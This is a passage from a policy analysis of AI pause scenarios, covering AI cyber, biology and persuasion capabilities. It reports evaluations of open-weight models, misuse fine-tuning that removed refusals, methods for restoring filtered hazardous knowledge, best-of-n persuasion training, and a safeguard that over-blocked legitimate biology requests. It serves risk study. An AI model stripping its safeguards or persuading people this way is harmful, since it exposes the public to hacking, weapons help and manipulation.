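| 6 times | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The assumed rate of progress matters more than where the limit is set. Making the limit ten times stricter adds about two years at the lowest rate and about seven months at the highest. A single published method can also use up much of the time a limit provides. Ho's article includes an estimate that early reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks, although reasoning models cost more to run. At 3 times a year, that gain equals about two years of ordinary progress.

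Which row applies depends partly on when the pause begins. If a company has already trained a model with the dangerous capability and outsiders can query it, the faster catch-up rates are plausible. If nobody has reached the capability, outsiders have no such model to copy, and the slower rates are a better guide. A threshold would therefore give a government more time if it acted before anyone trained such a model.

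### Whether small experiments are enough

The table assumes that methods would keep improving at past rates during a pause. But those rates come from years when developers were also using far more compute each year, and some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. If a new method needs 10 units of compute where the old one needed 50, the gain is 5. The gain is the same at every scale for some methods, but for others it grows as developers use more compute, so a small experiment underestimates their value at large scale.

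The group removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much efficiency it lost. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10. The group then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the architecture they replaced, at a range of small sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times.

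A better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text also helped more at larger scales. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress from 2012 to 2023 that the group could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from developers applying these two with more and more compute. That source of progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

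This can be compatible with Barnett's finding that modest hardware was enough for many innovations. The inventors of the Transformer, a leading example in both studies, needed only eight chips, but most of its value appeared when others used it at a much larger scale. A compute cap would have prevented most of that benefit, though it might not have prevented the invention.

Other methods help so little at small scale that researchers might never notice them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that did little for the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale, according to Ho. A lab limited to small runs would miss some good methods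 and waste effort on some bad ones.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, disagrees. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at the leading companies now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers have. If Josephson is right, companies could keep making progress without frontier-scale runs, but not under a cap of eight chips.

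There are also reasons to be cautious about Gundlach's result. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude. The 2023 level is only about 1.3 × 10²² operations, so a project allowed 10²⁴ could get most of the gains the group describes. The threshold would deny it only gains that appear at still larger scales.

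Better data may explain much of the remaining progress, and it doesn't obviously require larger runs. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Developers could keep filtering text and building practice tasks during a pause, so progress would probably slow but not stop, though nobody has run experiments large enough to show by how much.

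### Methods already published and methods still to come

All 36 innovations on Barnett's list are public, like DeepSeek's recipe, so anyone with enough chips could keep using them during a pause. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need to reach the same capability. A lagging developer could therefore become much more efficient during a pause without any new discoveries. But part of that difference comes from methods that companies keep secret, so a lagging developer couldn't catch up completely just by reading papers.

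A pause could delay the discovery of new training methods, but only if it restricts experiments as well as final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If a government had banned only those runs, OpenAI could have used the other 90 percent to keep looking for better methods.

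Even a limit of 10²⁴ operations on each research project would not have blocked any innovation on Barnett's list, because the most compute-intensive one took about 3.9 × 10²³. If computing needs keep rising as he projects, the same limit would affect about half of the more compute-intensive innovations by 2028, unless researchers learned to use less. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also need some legal limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

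## Cyber capability in openly available models

Legal limits on research would only hold back methods that nobody has found yet. The method DeepSeek published may already be enough to train a model to hack. It needs automatic checks, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. Security contests have long used such checks: players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and succeed if they submit the right text. The same check can score a model during training.

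Hacking relies on ordinary programming skill. Someone looking for a security flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it will do in cases its author overlooked, and run it to check. A programmer fixing a bug does much the same, so a company that trains a model only to write better software is likely to make it better at hacking too.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, shows how much later training can add to a base model. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and every gain came from later training. Z.ai reported a 50 percent improvement on its own coding benchmark and more than twice GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting security flaws, and wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The later training consisted of more reinforcement learning and artificial practice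 environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also had the model practice cyber tasks. Some of the gain therefore came from direct training, so the result doesn't prove that coding practice alone produces hacking skill. The difference hardly matters for a pause, because both kinds of practice use the public method and neither needed a new base model. It matters more that Z.ai is a large developer, since a small group might not be able to afford the same training.

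### What the leading models could do in spring 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. One of its tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

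AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In AISI's May tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one model family.

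AISI also gives models about 95 shorter tasks, each testing a particular skill, to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timings for over a third of the tasks and experts' guesses for the rest. It then calculates a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

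In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Cyber and software engineering skills have therefore improved at similar speeds. This may be because training in one helps the other, but growing computing power could also explain it.

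Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### How far behind the downloadable models were

In July 2026, AISI gave its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

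On 70 of the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 also got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These results give the headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. The estimate leaves out V4-Pro's result on the 32-step network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. The estimate therefore describes the best open model on each test, and the lag seems to be longer on long attacks than on individual skills.

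The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to a similar conclusion about Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and its overall capabilities closer to those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025), so Z.ai was further behind in general than in hacking.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months and 2.8 in seven. When the leading closed model can reliably do two-hour tasks, open models four months behind would be limited to tasks of about 67 minutes, and those seven months behind to about 43 minutes.

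AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it had made no special effort to draw out their full capability. OpenAI had made that effort with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, by training it for misuse. AISI also warned that its July result applied only to hacking and was no basis for predicting whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

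### Whether the April ability arrived on time

Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in April 2026. If downloadable models lag it by 4 to 7 months, one would have the same ability between August and November 2026.

The first candidate came slightly early, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. The company later published the model's weights, as TechInformed confirms. The British and American institutes tested it together in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides the 32-step network, they used ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits, or code that takes advantage of them. The most serious result is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code.

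Z.ai then released GLM-5.3's weights. Several organizations tested the model, including Z.ai's competitor Anthropic and the security testing company Irregular. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards make much more hacking ability available to malicious users. Anthropic's ExploitBench figures appear in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), and Irregular's appear in Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

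| Open-weight model | Test | Its result | Closed models, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32-step network (UK AISI and CAISI) | 1 of 10 attempts, average 17 steps | Mythos Preview in April: 3 of 10, average 22 steps |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, most serious result (UK AISI and CAISI) | 0 of 41 | Best models in July: 20 of 41 on average |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, complete exploits (Kumari) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
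| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's multi-stage attacks (Qazinform) | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and three in ten with a rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of steps is more useful, and by that measure Kimi K3 was closer to Opus 4.6, from February, than to Mythos Preview. This suggests a lag of about five months, although Kimi K3's only complete attack came just over three months after Mythos Preview's first.

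GLM-5.3 has the better claim to have matched Mythos Preview, at least in writing exploits. The difference between 50 and 56 successes is negligible, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Other evidence is less favorable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, which was released in August, where the closed frontier stood in January or February on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. That was before Mythos Preview. Irregular also examined successful runs from a test of finding flaws in open-source software and found that the model had partly reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80 percent of them, so it may do worse on code it has never seen.

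The forecast held for writing exploits. In long attacks, a downloadable model completed the whole network attack once, but was less reliable than Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping a long attack going, but Kimi K3 had no verified successes in the hardest set of tasks.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

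Frontier models kept improving while open models were catching up. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

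OpenAI first treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in February 2026, as a precaution because it thought the model might be dangerous enough for that rating, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex and other models on AISI's shorter tasks in June, about four months after OpenAI first treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

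AISI has since tested Astra independently on Zero Energy, its newest test network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI told the models what to achieve but not how. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. These results are close to OpenAI's second description of a Critical model, though only in a simulation.

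Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects downloadable models with Astra's cyber capabilities to appear during 2027. He used a newer AISI estimate that open models trail by 4 to 6 months. Since Astra was released in September 2026, that would mean January to March 2027.

### From simulated networks to real ones

The 32-step network is an easy target because it contains a planted attack route, nobody is defending it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defenses.

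Zero Energy removes only some of these doubts. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team to notice an attack and respond. AISI switched off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Haigh therefore doesn't take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

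But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and human guidance or a bigger budget could improve the results.

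Money is not much of an obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker can afford to run an unreliable model many times. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90 percent after 22 attempts. At GLM-5.2's price, those 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. This calculation is less applicable to a defended network, where every failed attempt may alert someone. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill.

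Some skeptics point to what has happened since April. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* argues that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against the most alarming predictions, but it applies less to open-weight models, because OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and ban those who misuse it. Nobody can do that for a model running on an attacker's own machines, and AISI notes that users with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

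The security company Dream found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, Axios reports. AI-assisted attacks have also targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not that the attacks would have failed without it.

Defenders use the same models. According to Axios, Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding over 2,400 flaws and rates more than 1,000 of them as high or critical. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the American models' safeguards had blocked its requests for help. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems.

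Z.ai reports that its model GLM-5.3 beats leading American models at finding known flaws but trails them at exploiting those flaws. This favors defenders, who need to find and fix flaws, over attackers, who need working exploits. But finding a flaw protects an organization only once it installs the fix. Haigh now recommends doing so within hours, and many organizations take far longer.

### What a pause would have changed

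Suppose the leading American companies had all stopped training in May 2026 while Chinese developers continued at the same speed. Nobody would have had Astra's abilities in September. A Chinese model would have been the first to match them, in early 2027, so the pause would have delayed these abilities by 4 to 6 months. But if that model was open-weight, the pause would not have changed when a small malicious group got it. Defenders would have been worse off, because they would have lost the months in which they could use Astra and attackers had nothing as good. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview to provide this kind of head start, and they found more than 10,000 flaws.

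If Chinese developers depend on the American frontier, a pause would have delayed the downloadable model beyond early 2027. The measured lag is not enough to determine whether they do, because it shows how closely they follow American developers but not what would happen if those developers stopped.

A pause that also bound Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek could have delayed the downloadable model even if those companies don't depend on American developers. Stopping them from making new base models would not have been enough, because Z.ai more than doubled its results at exploiting software flaws in two months without a new base model.

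## Biological capability: tests on an open model and in a laboratory

Z.ai could improve GLM-5.3's hacking so quickly because a program can check whether an attack worked. In biology, a program can check only some of the work. It can mark a multiple-choice question about viruses as easily as a mathematics problem, so developers can use the public method to train a model on written biology. Laboratory work is harder to check because cells take days to grow and experiments fail for reasons that are hard to trace. People also learn much of the skill by watching and practicing, and rarely write it down.

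R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during training. Nobody could run that many laboratory experiments to score a model's advice, so a developer has to train on written questions and hope the ability carries over to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested how far such training could raise an open model's written scores, while a separate group tested whether AI models helped beginners in a laboratory.

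### OpenAI trains its own model for misuse

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with AI expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train a downloaded one further.

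The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability hardly suffered. The team then trained one version to answer biology questions with web search, and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared both with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. They also compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

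In biology, the misuse-trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did better than human experts on long written answers about biological threats, where the experts scored about 20 percent. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had made extra training data for this weakness. A strong expert gets 54 percent on one such test. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

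Most of the improvement in biology came from training the model to stop refusing questions and to get better at looking things up on the web. There is less evidence that the training taught it much new biology.

The hacking version improved even less. After it practiced on 264 challenges from security contests, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It failed every attempt on five simulated networks unless the team gave it hints, and so did o3. The usual problems were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

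According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the misuse-trained model did not reach the High level in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. The Chinese models in the comparison had no misuse training, so Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage over them.

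The conclusion about hacking was out of date within a year, once GLM-5.2 roughly matched a model that OpenAI treated as High. In biology, o3 was already a weak comparison when the study came out, because OpenAI had been treating its ChatGPT Agent as High since July 2025. The study also warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release standing out.

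### A release judged against other open models

Meta's assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, relies on the kind of comparison that this warning concerns. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sets it beside three open-weight models that people could already download. These are the results on three of SecureBio's tests, in percent:

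| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 22.0 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 40.7 |
| Working with human pathogens | 31.0 | 31.2 | 33.2 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| Solving problems in molecular biology | 33.0 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 47.4 |

The models' scores have margins of error of about six to nine points. Code World Model scored level with the experts and below the other models, so Meta rated its risk "moderate" and concluded that releasing it would add little to what was already available. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it doesn't establish whether the models already available are safe, and gpt-oss scored well above the experts on all three tests.

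Meta did no misuse training because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, because only one expert has to do the work. As Wallace and colleagues point out, people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which a novice can download.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are a great help to beginners in the laboratory, as the models' success against experts on written questions about failed experiments might suggest. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet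 plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent).

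This result doesn't prove that AI is no help. So few people succeeded that chance had a large effect, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

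The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6 percent, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised that rate to about 12 percent.

The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. If the true completion rate with AI had been 40 percent, a result as low as 4 in 77 would have been extraordinarily unlikely. Any true rate above about 13 percent is hard to reconcile with the result.

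The less demanding measures are more informative because more people succeeded at them. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, with one exception out of 22. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. From the same model, they estimate an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how rare successes were, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

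Part of the gap between written tests and laboratory work comes from the user. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and an expert can often recognize a bad answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the weeks, the AI group's confidence in the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

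The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. It provided the laboratory and materials, including synthetic DNA, which companies can refuse to sell to suspicious customers. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

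### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic took its first major precaution with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic applied stricter protections when it released the model in May 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons. The trial doesn't refute that judgment, because it couldn't rule out a significant effect either.

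Anthropic uses separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with novel ones, and it treats its recent models as having reached the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision of the novel-weapons threshold, so judgments made before and after the revision may not be directly comparable.

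Anthropic now thinks the models available during the trial were much less useful than its current ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company thinks Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but newer models can. The trial tested beginners, however, and people with hands-on skills may gain more from a model's advice because they can check it.

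The same Anthropic report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In one case, Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. It regards the cases as evidence of what the models can do, but not as evidence that anyone would have built a weapon.

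Almost all of this rests on Anthropic's own tests and investigations. The company can also adjust its safeguards as it learns. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent, because the safeguards were stopping too much legitimate work. It still bars virology and toxicology. The developer of an open-weight model can't adjust its safeguards after release, and OpenAI's experiment showed how easily further training removes refusals. If open-weight developers want lasting protection, they have to limit what the model learns before they release it.

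### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering means removing hazardous text before a base model trains on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text that excluded documents with terms related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones on tests of the hazardous subjects, but just as well on unrelated tests.

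The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on relevant scientific papers. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

That is a large improvement, but the protection still takes little computing power to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its accompanying tests, and covers only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. The protection therefore depends mainly on how hard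 the missing information is to collect.

Later studies have made the filters stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, took about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model to reach the same level in medicine. With whole documents removed, it took only about 30 times as much. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, though leading open models are hundreds of times larger than any in the study.

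In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by regularly training the model to get worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. With a model of about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much additional training to restore the medical knowledge as with filtering alone. But that was still only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data.

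Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. But about $80 of computing restored the lost performance in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Protein models are a less favorable case for filtering, because anyone can get the missing sequences from public databases.

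### Whether reasoning training could restore the knowledge

These experiments all tried to restore knowledge by training on text, and none tested whether reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek published could do it. Such training works only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. A model can sometimes work out a mathematical result it has never read, but not an arbitrary fact about a particular virus. Reinforcement learning alone should therefore restore few missing facts. It might restore conclusions that follow from science the model was allowed to learn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data.

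However, a reasoning model with a web browser doesn't need to remember the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no defense they tried survived further training combined with such passages. They point out that if a fact is easy to look up, a person could find it without AI. A model may still help, though, by combining facts or explaining why an experiment failed.

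Filtering in released models has been less thorough than in these experiments. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. The remaining data was evidently enough for gpt-oss to learn the subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

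Accurately labeling what to remove from an enormous body of text is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores an alternative, which is to concentrate the hazardous knowledge during training in particular parameters that the developer can delete before release. Both approaches suit biology better than hacking, because dangerous biology depends on specialized facts, while hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

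Data filtering can only protect base models that developers have not yet trained. For groups that rely on downloaded models, a halt to new open base models would therefore limit biological capability more than hacking capability. But if only the leading American companies stopped, another company could release an open base model trained on unfiltered data.

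## Persuasion: training models to change beliefs

Data filtering does little to limit a model's ability to persuade. A model arguing about immigration policy uses the same statistics and arguments as one helping with homework, so developers have no separate body of dangerous facts to remove.

Persuasion and deception are a model's two main epistemic capabilities, the abilities that affect what people believe and how well they can judge it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. In practice the two overlap, because a model can argue politely and at length using false claims.

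### Training without an automatic check

No program can check whether someone has changed their mind, so a developer has to ask the person what they believe before and after a conversation. This takes several minutes of human time for every example. Developers usually collect human reactions once and train a second model to predict them. DeepSeek did this when it rewarded R1 for helpfulness, and researchers have since done it for persuasion.

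*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. Researchers from AISI and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants exchanged messages with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions, and rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

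The group tried two kinds of persuasion training on open-weight models. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, the group trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This second method did not change the persuading model's parameters.

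Choosing among replies helps only if some are more persuasive than others. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical reply, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so writing more replies soon adds little. The reward model's mistakes also reduce the gain.

Conversations with people are the expensive part. At £12 an hour, the rate some of the same researchers paid participants in a later study, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A well-funded campaign could afford that, but a lone propagandist probably couldn't.

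### Size, further training and prompting

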